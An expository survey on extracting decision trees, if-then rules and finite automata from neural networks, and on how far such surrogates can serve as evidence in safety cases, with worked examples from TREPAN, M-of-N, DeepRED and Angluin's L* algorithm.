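# Extracted Rules and Surrogate Models as Evidence in Safety Arguments about Neural Networks

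## Surrogates, extracted rules and safety arguments

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples, and the network then turns an input into an output, such as a scan into a diagnosis, a loan application into a decision, or a page of text into the next word. Anyone with access can print out the weights, but a reader can learn almost nothing from several million numbers about what the network will output on an input nobody has tried. Since the 1990s, researchers have worked around this by building a surrogate, a much simpler model whose outputs nearly match the network's. They then read the surrogate instead of the network.

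*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, a well-known early method that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. A decision tree is a flow chart of simple questions ("is income above 30,000?") in which every path ends in an output.

People use surrogates to debug networks, to explain individual decisions, and as evidence about safety. An engineer might see that a decision tree extracted from a network never takes some dangerous action, and conclude that the network never takes it either. This inference assumes that if the network did take the action, the tree would too. The engineer may leave that assumption unstated because the inference feels natural when the tree came from the network.

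### The network and its copy

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, writes the network and its explanation as functions. The network *f* takes each input *x* to an output *f(x)*. The explanation *g* takes the same inputs to the same kind of output, approximates *f*, and is simple enough for a person to follow. This notation does not record how either model arrives at its output, so two models that give the same output for every input are the same function, even if they compute it differently.

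Building *g* is mostly ordinary machine learning with different labels. According to the survey *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), most rule-extraction techniques for feedforward networks (those in which signals run from input to output without loops) train a simpler model on the network's input features, with the network's predictions as the targets. For example, if a medical network was trained to predict patients' outcomes, its surrogate is trained to predict the network's outputs. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes surrogates from the toy models used in science, because a surrogate represents another model rather than a phenomenon in the world. For large language models, researchers also build replacement models, which are copies of the network with some internal parts replaced by more readable ones trained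 to imitate them.

An extracted rule is an if-then statement about a network's inputs and outputs, obtained from the trained network, such as "if income is below 20,000 and there is a missed payment, the output is *refuse*". A decision tree is a set of such rules, one for each path through it. A rule set may not give an answer for every input, and its coverage is the share of inputs for which it does. (*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) instead uses "coverage" to mean the share of test cases where a surrogate fits acceptably.) A rule is sound on a stated domain if it holds for the network on every input in that domain. A counterexample is an input on which the rule or surrogate disagrees with the network. One counterexample inside the domain makes the rule unsound.

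A global surrogate imitates the network over its whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input, such as one applicant's file. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) notes that a linear model would struggle to approximate a whole complex model but can do very well in the right region. However, a good local fit is no evidence about how the network behaves on inputs outside that region.

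A different weakness of global surrogates is that they can smooth away distinct regimes, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns. The textbook chapter *Global Model-Agnostic Methods* says that global methods in general describe a model's average behaviour. An average is enough for someone who wants a general picture, but it is less suited to safety work, where the regime smoothed away may be the rare one in which people get hurt.

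### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs, whereas accuracy is how closely a model's outputs agree with the truth. Suppose a network gives a yes-or-no answer for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A surrogate that gives the same answer as the network for every patient has 100% fidelity but 90% accuracy, because it copies the network's ten mistakes. A second surrogate that is right about all 100 patients has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. It is worse evidence about the network because it doesn't reproduce any of those mistakes.

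*NN2Rules* (2022) converts a network completely into a list of rules. The full list always agrees with the network, so both have the same accuracy on test data. Much other work does not aim for this agreement. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes extracting rules to explain a model, which researchers judge by fidelity, from extracting them to predict, which they judge mainly by accuracy on new data. It puts the related work on tree ensembles (models that pool the outputs of many decision trees) in the prediction group. A rule set with high accuracy may therefore come from researchers who were not particularly concerned with whether it matched the original model.

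Faithfulness is a stronger property than fidelity. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network uses to reach its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also point out that much of the field, when it infers faithfulness from fidelity, assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They do not claim that this assumption is true.

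If a surrogate's outputs differ from the network's, the surrogate has got something about the network wrong. But matching outputs alone don't show that the two reason the same way, so a reader can't use them to infer the network's reasons from the surrogate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. The model's inputs are age and criminal history but not race, which correlates with both. A surrogate could match the model's predictions fairly well with a rule that mentions race, and someone who read the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

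Something similar happens among models trained on the same task. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the "Rashomon effect", in which many models reach nearly identical performance while relying on different features or structures. (Equal performance is a looser tie than equal outputs, so this is supporting evidence for Rudin's point and no proof of it.)

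Papers define fidelity and faithfulness differently, so a reader who sees "95% fidelity" has to check what was compared. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, that is, agreement with the mechanisms the model used. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* distinguishes external fidelity, which is matching predictions, from internal fidelity, which researchers can assess by checking whether the surrogate and the original model rank the input features in the same order of importance. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is useful, but the race rule could pass such a test on inputs where the correlation holds.

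Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists validating them as an open problem. The proxies can contradict each other. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that, for any two of three published measures, some pair of explanations exists that the two measures rank in opposite orders. One of the three, sufficiency, keeps only the words an explanation picks out and checks whether the model's score holds up. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those words and checks whether the score falls. If a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, an explanation that names only "awful" does perfectly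 on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves choices open, and that an evaluator has to justify those choices for the use at hand.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition from the engineering literature that ends with "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The application and environment matter as much as the claim of safety. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Car makers, health services and builders of high-rise housing adopted them later, and AI developers have begun to do so. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026,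 still calls them an "aspirational north star".

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers start a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system. They then state the conditions under which they vouch for it, since few people care how a system behaves in a contrived scenario it was never meant for. Those conditions are the operating domain. The hazard region is the part of the operating domain where a wrong output could cause harm, and it may be very small.

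Within that context, the case is a tree of claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a common notation with three main components. Claims are statements about the world, evidence is the data at the bottom of the tree, and arguments connect evidence to claims or claims to each other. In the paper's hypothetical example, the claim is that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it, one for each activity involved. Even if all three are true, the seven-day claim does not follow, because there might be a delay between one activity and the next. The case therefore needs a side-claim, also called a warrant, that the activities follow one another without delay. Stating the side-claim makes the step valid and shows reviewers which assumption to challenge.

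A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence itself is sound. Surrogates are especially exposed to undercutting defeaters, because every statement about a surrogate tree may be correct and still provide little information about the network.

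Safety engineers call it a substitution when the writer of a safety case replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess, such as replacing a claim about a network with one about its surrogate. Barrett and colleagues describe this as turning "something measured" into "something useful". A substitution needs a side-claim to justify it. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists among its key claims that good performance in a debate game implies that the system is mostly honest.

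### From the surrogate to the network

A hypothetical hospital runs a network that takes in a patient's record each morning (age, diagnosis, pulse, blood oxygen, recent laboratory results) and outputs either *discharge* or *keep*. An analyst extracts a decision tree from the network. The tree fits on one page, and every path through it on which blood oxygen is below 88% (healthy people usually measure 95% or more) ends in *keep*. The hospital's safety team would like to claim that the network, like the tree, never advises discharge when blood oxygen is below 88%.

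The argument they would be making has this form:

1. The surrogate has property P.
2. The surrogate agrees with the network, to some degree, on some set of inputs.
3. So the network has P.

The first statement is usually easy to establish because someone can read the tree and check it, which is the appeal of a surrogate. The second, the linking premise, does not establish as it stands that the network also has P. Suppose a network has only four possible inputs and outputs 0 on three of them and 1 on the last, while its surrogate outputs 0 on all four. Let P be "never outputs 1". The surrogate has P and agrees with the network on three of the four inputs, but the network does not have P. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. If the network instead had a million inputs and output 1 on only one of them, a surrogate that always outputs 0 would agree with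 it on 99.9999% of inputs, and the network would still lack P.

If a surrogate has property P, the network must have it too, provided that the two agree on every input in the operating domain and P concerns only which outputs go with which inputs there. The full rule list of *NN2Rules* meets that standard for the networks the method can handle. But exactness makes a surrogate harder to read. Rao proves that an explanation much simpler than the network must disagree with it on at least one input, because if the two agreed everywhere they would be the same function and so equally simple. "Simple" here refers to the length of the shortest program that computes the function, which nobody can calculate in general, and a large network might in principle compute something with a short exact description. The theorem also doesn't show how many disagreements there are or whether any fall in the hazard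 region, which a safety team would want to know.

Rudin argues that if a surrogate matches the original model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a reader who cannot tell which tenth should trust neither model. That seems too strong as a general rule, because some claims can hold despite considerable disagreement between the models. Safety cases regularly include inductive steps, which aim only to make a conclusion credible, and an argument from a surrogate can be one of these, but it has to be strong. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the top claim required about 99.3% confidence in each component. A merely assumed premise linking the surrogate to the original is unlikely to reach that level.

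### What P may be

How much agreement is enough depends on what P says. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* imagines a charity whose AI agent goes through 10,000 tests without leaking a donor's details. One person reports that no leak occurred in those tests, and another announces that the agent cannot leak. Both are describing the same 10,000 tests, and they need very different evidence. With surrogates, five kinds of claim come up:

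- An existence claim: the network does this on at least one input. "There is a patient over 90 for whom the network advises discharge." The surrogate may suggest where to look, but running the network on that one record settles the matter.
- A frequency claim: the network does this on a certain share of inputs. "The network advises discharge for fewer than one in five patients with pneumonia." Such a claim means nothing until someone says which patients, in which hospital and over what period.
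- A universal claim: the network does this on every input in a stated domain. The sentence about 88% blood oxygen is of this kind, and one counterexample refutes it.
- A claim about which inputs or reasons the network uses. "The network advises *keep* for these patients because their blood oxygen is low." Perhaps it does, or perhaps it responds to their fast pulse, which tends to accompany low oxygen. Even perfect agreement on the records in the hospital's archive would not decide between the two. An intervention might: change the oxygen value, leave the rest of the record alone, and see whether the output changes.
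- A claim that some behaviour or mechanism is absent. "Nothing in the network responds to the patient's postcode." Absence of a behaviour, over a stated domain, is a universal claim in negative form. Absence of a mechanism is a larger claim, since a mechanism can sit in a network without affecting the output on any input that anyone has tried. And a surrogate is a poor place to look for it, because whoever built the surrogate made it simple by leaving things out.

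## How rules and decision trees are extracted from a network

In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed classifying extraction methods by how much of the network's interior they use, and researchers still use this scheme. A decompositional method builds rules from the weights or activations of the network's units. (A unit, or neuron, is one of the small calculations that make up a network, and its activation is the number it outputs.) A pedagogical method only feeds inputs to the network and records its outputs. An eclectic method combines the two approaches.

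Most decompositional methods simplify the weights or learn from a sample of activations, so in practice their rules hold only approximately, as pedagogical rules do. Rules derived from the exact weights could come with guarantees, because the weights determine the network's output for every possible input. Pedagogical rules lack this basis for a guarantee because they come from queries, which cover only the inputs somebody tried.

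### Reading the weights of one unit

Take a unit with four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 0 or 1. It fires (outputs roughly 1) when

3.2*a* + 2.9*b* + 3.0*c* + 1.5*d* > 5.

Any two of *a*, *b* and *c* add up to at least 5.9, which is enough to make the unit fire. Any one of them plus *d* adds up to at most 4.7, which is not enough. So the unit fires exactly when at least two of *a*, *b* and *c* are on. This rule is correct for all 16 possible inputs and doesn't need *d*.

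If the weight on *d* is raised from 1.5 to 2.1, the unit fires with only *a* and *d* on, where the sum is 5.3, and with only *c* and *d* on, where it is 5.1. It does not fire with only *b* and *d* on, because the sum is 5.0, which does not exceed 5. The rule "at least two of *a*, *b* and *c*" is now wrong on two of the 16 inputs, because the unit fires on both when the rule predicts that it won't. If firing pushes the hospital's network towards *discharge*, the safety team needs to know about those two inputs more than any others.

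A unit with four inputs might fire exactly when at least two of *a*, *b* and *c* are on, or when *d* is on together with *a* or *c*. A program can find such a rule by testing every subset of the unit's inputs to see which ones guarantee that it fires. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that this exhaustive search would reproduce the network's behaviour if every unit were either fully on or fully off, but that nobody can run it on a network of realistic size. Four inputs have 16 subsets, and fifty have more than a thousand trillion.

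Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, avoid the search with a method called M-of-N, named after rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". They designed it for networks that start as a set of expert rules, which a program translates into weights before training refines them. In such networks the weights tend to cluster, and the units start with meanings that people can name. The method assumes that training has not changed those meanings much.

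M-of-N first groups links with similar weights and gives every link in a group the group's average weight. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* form one group, with an average of 3.03, and *d* stands alone at 2.1. This step alone changes the unit's behavior, because *b* and *d* now add up to 5.13 and make it fire, which they did not do before.

Next, the method uses two tests to remove groups that seem not to matter. The first removes a group if it can never change whether the sum exceeds the threshold. This test correctly removes *d* if its weight is 1.5 but keeps it if the weight is 2.1. The second test sets a group's contribution to zero and checks whether the unit switches on or off as a result for any training example. If no training example has *d* on together with exactly one of *a*, *b* and *c*, this test removes *d* even at a weight of 2.1, leaving the short, wrong rule. The program then retrains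 the thresholds with the weights frozen, writes each unit out as a rule and simplifies the rule where it can.

Only the arithmetic test is safe, and only for the averaged unit. Towell and Shavlik write that nobody can limit the kinds of differences between the rules and a reasonably complex network without copying a unit exactly. They attribute most of the errors to the combined effect of many small weights that were dropped.

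Their extracted rules disagreed with the network far more often on examples that the network got wrong. In one task, recognising promoters (the short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene), the rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples, but on only 10% of those the network got wrong. The 10% figure must rest on few cases, since 99% agreement overall means the network was wrong on no more than about 2% of the examples. But a second DNA task gave the same pattern, with 93% agreement overall and 31% where the network was wrong. The rules mostly corrected the network's mistakes, which makes them weaker evidence about the network.

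### Growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN requires only the training data and the ability to run the network on new inputs, not access to its weights, so it also works on other opaque models. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) later applied it to groups of networks and to networks that predicted exchange rates or controlled elevators.

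Like most rule-extraction techniques, TREPAN would start by relabelling each of the hospital's records with the network's output. Craven and Shavlik call the network the "oracle".

An ordinary tree-growing program divides the records with each question, so it may choose the questions near the bottom of the tree using only a handful of patients. If only 30 records satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node, such as "over 80" and "blood oxygen below 92%", TREPAN can generate more patients who satisfy the same conditions. It runs the network on them and continues until it has enough to choose a question (Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000). It draws each feature separately, according to how often the values occur in the training data, so it can produce a six-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, and some of the tree's questions may fit the network's behaviour on patients who don't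 exist.

TREPAN chooses a question by first finding the single yes-or-no condition that best separates the inputs by the network's output. It then searches for a better m-of-n condition, starting from that one. At each step it adds one condition to the list and either keeps the number that must hold the same or raises it by one. The search can miss a better question because it is greedy, taking the best improvement at each step without going back.

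The program also has to decide which part of the tree to extend next. It scores each unfinished node *n* by

*f(n)* = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is estimated for those inputs alone. The node with the highest score comes first. This is a sensible way to raise average agreement quickly, and it puts rare cases last. Suppose half of all patients reach one node, where the tree already agrees with the network 98% of the time. Its score is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. If 1% of patients reach another node, where the tree does no better than a coin toss, that node scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and has to wait. If the hazard region lies there, the tree may reach its size limit before anyone has looked at it.

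A branch stops growing when nearly all inputs that reach it get the same output from the network, or when the tree reaches its size limit. Craven and Shavlik's settings required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs at a leaf get the same output. A leaf marked *keep* can therefore pass the test even if the network advises *discharge* for one in twenty-five of the patients who reach it. The size limit in the experiments was 15 questions, and a leaf created because the tree reached that limit has not passed the 95% test.

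Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks. On test examples the trees agreed with their networks 94.1% of the time for heart disease, 95.9% for predicting a congressman's party from his votes, 92.4% for finding protein-coding DNA and 85.7% for finding promoters. The trees were small, with 9 to 12 questions on average. They were also more accurate than trees grown directly from the data (81.8% against 71.0% for heart disease), which helps explain the method's appeal. On the promoter task the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%), so in some respects it modelled the DNA as much as the network.

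TREPAN gives only a statistical assurance at each leaf that passes the 95% test, and this assurance applies to the mixture of real and invented inputs that the program drew. Showing that a rule is sound requires a proof based on the network's weights. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun developed an early technique that can provide such a proof.

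### Networks with several layers

M-of-N can leave hidden units (the ones between input and output) in its rules because those units have names. Hidden units in an ordinary deep network have no names, so a doctor can't use a rule such as "if unit 14 exceeds 0.3, then *discharge*" until someone translates the condition on the hidden unit into conditions on the inputs.

DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published in 2016, works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) uses a similar backward pass and gives a small example. The example network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers. It should output 1 when exactly one input is 1.

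1. They run the network on the training data and record every activation. A tree-learning program finds that the answer is 0 whenever a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at or below −0.37, and 1 otherwise.
2. They treat "at or below −0.37" as a new label and learn to predict it from the first hidden layer. It holds when one unit there is at or below 0.22, or above 0.75.
3. They do the same again from the inputs. The unit is at or below 0.22 when both inputs are 0, and above 0.75 when both are 1.

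Together, the rules give 0 when the two inputs are equal and 1 when they differ, which is correct for all four possible inputs. But the thresholds come from the activations that those four inputs produced. If the network also accepted values between 0 and 1, the procedure would not show that −0.37 was still the right threshold.

DeepRED substitutes each layer's rules into the next until only inputs remain, which can multiply the number of rules. If a rule has four conditions and each is replaced by three alternatives one layer down, the rule becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules. ECLAIRE (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this layer-by-layer substitution. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's activations. It then learns rules that predict directly from the inputs when the whole if-part of each of those rules holds. The final rule set combines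 the input-based rules from all the layers.

Both methods use the network's internals, but they get their rules by fitting a small model to the training data at each translation step, not by deriving them from the weights. Each of these models has its own errors, and in DeepRED an error at one layer carries over into the next. Neither method guarantees anything about inputs outside the data.

Trieu and Son keep the layers separate. They leave all the rules in a logic program, written in answer set programming, and use a solver to work out which output follows from a given input. The program grows only in proportion to the network, but they acknowledge that it may still be too long to inspect by eye. They tested the method on an artificial task with ten input features, of which only two matter. Across five network designs, the networks were right on 95.1% to 96.3% of test examples and the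 extracted programs on 92.6% to 94%. On a harder version with three relevant features, the networks were right on 90.3% to 92.3% and the programs on 80.7% to 83.4%.

These figures are all accuracies. Trieu and Son discuss fidelity, but they define it by comparing the two accuracies and don't report how often the program and network produce the same output. The accuracies only give a range for this agreement. In the best design, the network was wrong on 3.7% of examples and the program on 6%, so they agreed on between 90.3% of examples, if their mistakes never coincided, and 97.7%, if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. For the best program on the harder task, the range is 75.3% to 91.5%. In the algorithm as Trieu and Son print it, the first step learns to predict the true labels from the last hidden layer and does not use the network's own outputs, so the program may also correct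 the network's mistakes.

The paper also shows that extraction can be unstable. Trieu and Son ran ECLAIRE on one of their designs five times, holding back a different fifth of the data each time. Its rules were 99.5% accurate in one run and about 65% accurate in another. The accuracy of their own method varied less. A safety team that extracted rules only once and got 99.5% accuracy would have no way of knowing that another run could be so much less accurate.

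### Rules about what the activations indicate

Feature-guided analysis produces if-then rules that use a network's activations to predict something a person can recognise in the input. A rule might be "if unit 15 is at most 0.68 and unit 9 is at most 0.34, the image contains a pedestrian". Engineers label a set of images by hand, record the activations and grow a decision tree that predicts the label from the activations. They keep only the pure leaves, where every training image has the same label.

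Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, rebuilt the method because its code was not public, and tested it on handwritten digits and on microscope images of lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. For each feature, they took the pure leaf that held the most training images. When the resulting rules applied to a test image, they were nearly always right, with an average precision of 99.63% for digits and 99.37% for lymphoma. But on average they identified only 60.30% of the digit images that had the feature, and 46.08% of the lymphoma images. The rules give no answer on the rest, so a safety argument based on them does not cover roughly half of the images that have the feature. The digit rules had 23 conditions on average and the longest had 52, which is a lot for a rule that is meant to be readable.

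The precision figures also come from favourable conditions. Before growing the trees, Formica and colleagues removed the images that the network had misclassified. For lymphoma, they had a diagnosis for each whole slide but not for the small patches cut from it, so they used an existing network's predictions as labels and kept only the patches that this network scored above 95%, about 86% of the total. Their lymphoma rules therefore apply to inputs that a network already classified with high confidence, whereas a safety team would expect problems in the hard cases.

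A rule taken from a pure leaf can also fail on new images. In the original study, which used 450 runway images from an aircraft-taxiing system, one rule about the aircraft's position was right on every training image it applied to but on only 13.5% of the test images. Formica and colleagues had far more data and saw no such drop, so the amount of data probably matters a lot. The share of images that the rules caught also depended heavily on the network. When Formica and colleagues repeated the lymphoma experiment with five versions of one network, trained on different parts of the data, that share ranged from 67% to 90%.

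Even a perfect rule of this kind would show only that the activations carry information about a feature. Determining whether the network uses that information to reach its output would require an intervention.

### Networks built to be read exactly

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, aims to train a network in which every unit is already a logical connective, so that no approximation is needed afterwards.

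Each unit adds up its inputs with weights of −1, 0 or +1, adds a whole number called the bias, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If a unit has two inputs *x* and *y*, both with weight +1, a bias of −1 makes it compute *x* + *y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The result is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit is an "and". With a bias of 0 it computes *x* + *y*, capped at 1, and is an "or". A weight of −1 stands for "not". For inputs between 0 and 1, the same sums define "and" and "or" in Łukasiewicz logic, where a statement can be partly true. More generally, a unit with *p* weights of +1 and *n* weights of −1 is an "and" if its bias is 1 − *p* and an "or" if its bias is *n*. When every unit fits one of these two patterns, a reader can write the network as a formula that computes exactly the same function.

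Whole-number weights alone are not enough, however. Three inputs with weight +1 and a bias of −1 make a unit that fires when at least two of the three are on, which is neither an "and" (the bias would have to be −2) nor an "or" (it would have to be 0). Leandro's procedure then splits the unit into two two-input units and keeps the closest match. The candidates are formulas such as "(*x* and *y*) or *z*", and each is wrong on one of the eight possible yes-or-no inputs. The result is again an approximation, for a two-out-of-three pattern that M-of-N handles easily, though here at least the procedure measures the error of each replacement.

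Leandro also proves a result about deeper networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that adds them has two weights of +1, so it is an exact "and" when its bias is −1 and an exact "or" when its bias is 0, whatever happens inside the layer. This helps only in part, because a formula is still approximate if the pieces it joins are approximate.

The experiments produced few exact readings. The paper reports one, a formula for an artificial benchmark about describing robots, which combines body shape and jacket colour and is 97.2% accurate. It came from one of ten training runs, which averaged 71.4% accuracy. On a breast cancer dataset, the training method that yields exact formulas never reached whole-number weights in ten attempts. Leandro also presents a readable formula for heart disease with 85% accuracy. Its units, as printed, fit the two patterns,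 which would make it a second exact reading. But the results table gives exactly 60% for all ten runs of the training method that supposedly produced it, so the 85% needs checking before anyone relies on it.

The heart disease results also show that exact extraction can come with lower accuracy. Average accuracy was between 57% and 61% for the three training methods, no better than calling every patient in the test set healthy. On the same collection of patients, the ordinary networks that Craven and Shavlik trained in 1995 averaged 84.5%. An exact formula needs no linking premise, but the hospital would have to be willing to deploy the less accurate network.

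## How automata are extracted by queries and counterexamples

A decision tree suits a network whose input is a fixed list of features, such as one patient's record. Many networks instead process sequences of any length, one symbol at a time. The symbols may be letters, words, or the commands in a log. A readable copy of such a network needs some memory of earlier symbols, and is usually a finite automaton.

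A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, one of which is the start state. Each symbol it reads moves it to a state that depends only on the current state and the symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if reading the string leaves it in one of them. For example, an automaton for strings with an even number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s needs four states, one for each combination of odd and even counts. The strings that an automaton accepts are its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

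### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, finds the automaton for an unknown regular language by sending two kinds of query to a "teacher". The teacher answers a membership query by saying whether a given string is in the language, and an equivalence query by saying whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher also supplies a counterexample.

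Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, use the even-even language as their running example. A run on it could go like this:

1. The program asks about the empty string, *a* and *b*. The answers are yes (zero is even), no and no. Since *a* gets a different answer from the empty string, it needs a state of its own. The program then asks about *aa* (yes) and *ab* (no), and proposes an automaton with two states.
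2. The teacher returns the counterexample *bb*, which is in the language although the proposed automaton rejects it.
3. So far *a* and *b* have looked alike, because both get a no. But *aa* gets a yes and *ba* gets a no, so *a* and *b* must lead to different states. The next proposal has three states.
4. The teacher returns *abb*, which the automaton wrongly accepts. It shows that *b* and *ab* also need different states, because adding another *b* gives a yes for one and a no for the other.
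5. The third proposal has four states and is correct.

The program keeps the answers in an observation table, with a row for each string and a column for each ending it has tried. These are the rows that become the four states:

| String so far | Nothing added | *a* added | *b* added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| *a* | no | yes | no |
| *b* | no | no | yes |
| *ab* | no | no | no |

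Strings with identical rows share a state because no ending tried so far distinguishes them. Before proposing each automaton, the program checks that adding one symbol to a listed string never produces a new row, and that adding the same symbol to two strings with identical rows produces strings whose rows are also identical. If either check fails, the program adds a row or a column and makes more membership queries.

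*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that L* finds the smallest correct automaton in a polynomial number of steps if all the answers fit one regular language. Mascherbauer and Aichernig gave the first computer-checked proof of the algorithm, and their proof separates two requirements on the teacher. If every counterexample is real, L* terminates with an automaton that has no more states than the smallest correct one. For the result to be correct, the teacher must also never approve a wrong automaton. A teacher that overlooks counterexamples can therefore leave L* with an automaton that has too few states, and a missing state may be one that represents dangerous behavior.

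### Why nobody can answer the equivalence query exactly

When the network is the teacher, a membership query is easy to answer by running the network on the string. An equivalence query covers infinitely many strings, and there is no direct way to answer it from the network.

The early work concerned recurrent neural networks, which keep a list of numbers, the state vector, and update it after each symbol. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent language model of a common type is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. Their proof allows the network's numbers to have unlimited precision. On a real computer each number has a fixed number of bits, so the recurrent network is itself a finite automaton, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025)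 note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, but it has far too many states to list. A state vector of 100 numbers at 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 964 digits.

Checking equivalence is no easier for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, the worst-case time for a simplified kind of transformer grows doubly exponentially with its size. A particular trained network may be much easier to check, but nobody can count on that in advance. Trying every string is also impractical. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model may need as many queries as there are inputs. An alphabet of 28 symbols gives about 300 trillion strings of length ten.

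### Random sampling and its guarantee

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proposed a substitute for the equivalence query. The program draws strings at random from some fixed distribution and compares the automaton's answer with the teacher's on each one. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the program treats the automaton as correct. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, give the number of strings needed for the *i*-th equivalence query as

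(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i*·ln 2), rounded up.

Here ε is the highest rate of disagreement the user will tolerate, and δ is the risk the user accepts of ending up with an automaton that exceeds it. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first equivalence query requires 3,689 strings and the tenth 9,928.

If the automaton is wrong on at least a share ε of strings, the chance that *q* random strings all miss the errors is at most (1 − ε)^*q*, which is less than e^(−ε*q*). With *q* from the formula, this is at most δ/2^*i*. Each equivalence query could accept a bad automaton, so the bound is halved each time to keep the total risk below δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

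A team that follows this procedure can be 95% confident that the automaton disagrees with the network on no more than 0.1% of strings from the distribution the team sampled. The guarantee holds only for that distribution, and even there, the strings on which the two disagree could all fall in the hazard region.

Sampling is especially weak when the behaviour of interest depends on structure that random strings rarely have. For example, among ten-symbol strings made of the 26 letters and the two parentheses, only about one in three million has balanced parentheses nested three deep. An automaton that wrongly rejected all of those strings would almost certainly pass a test on 3,689 ten-symbol strings drawn uniformly at random.

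### Searching the network's states for counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's state vectors to look for counterexamples more cleverly. Their method divides the space of possible state vectors into regions and treats all vectors in a region as one state. This gives a second, rough automaton to compare with the one that L* proposes. At first there is a single region. The program walks through both automata in parallel, starting with the shortest strings, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

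- The network and the proposed automaton give different answers on the string just reached. The program returns that string to L* as a counterexample.
- Two strings end in the same region but in different states of the proposed automaton. Suppose the strings are *a* and *b*. L* only proposes automata without redundant states, so some ending must separate the two, for instance because the automaton accepts *aa* and rejects *ba*. The program runs the network on *aa* and *ba*. If the network contradicts the automaton on either, that string is a counterexample. If the automaton is right about both, the region contains vectors that behave differently, and the program splits it.

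After each split the walk begins again. If it finishes without a conflict, the program accepts the proposed automaton.

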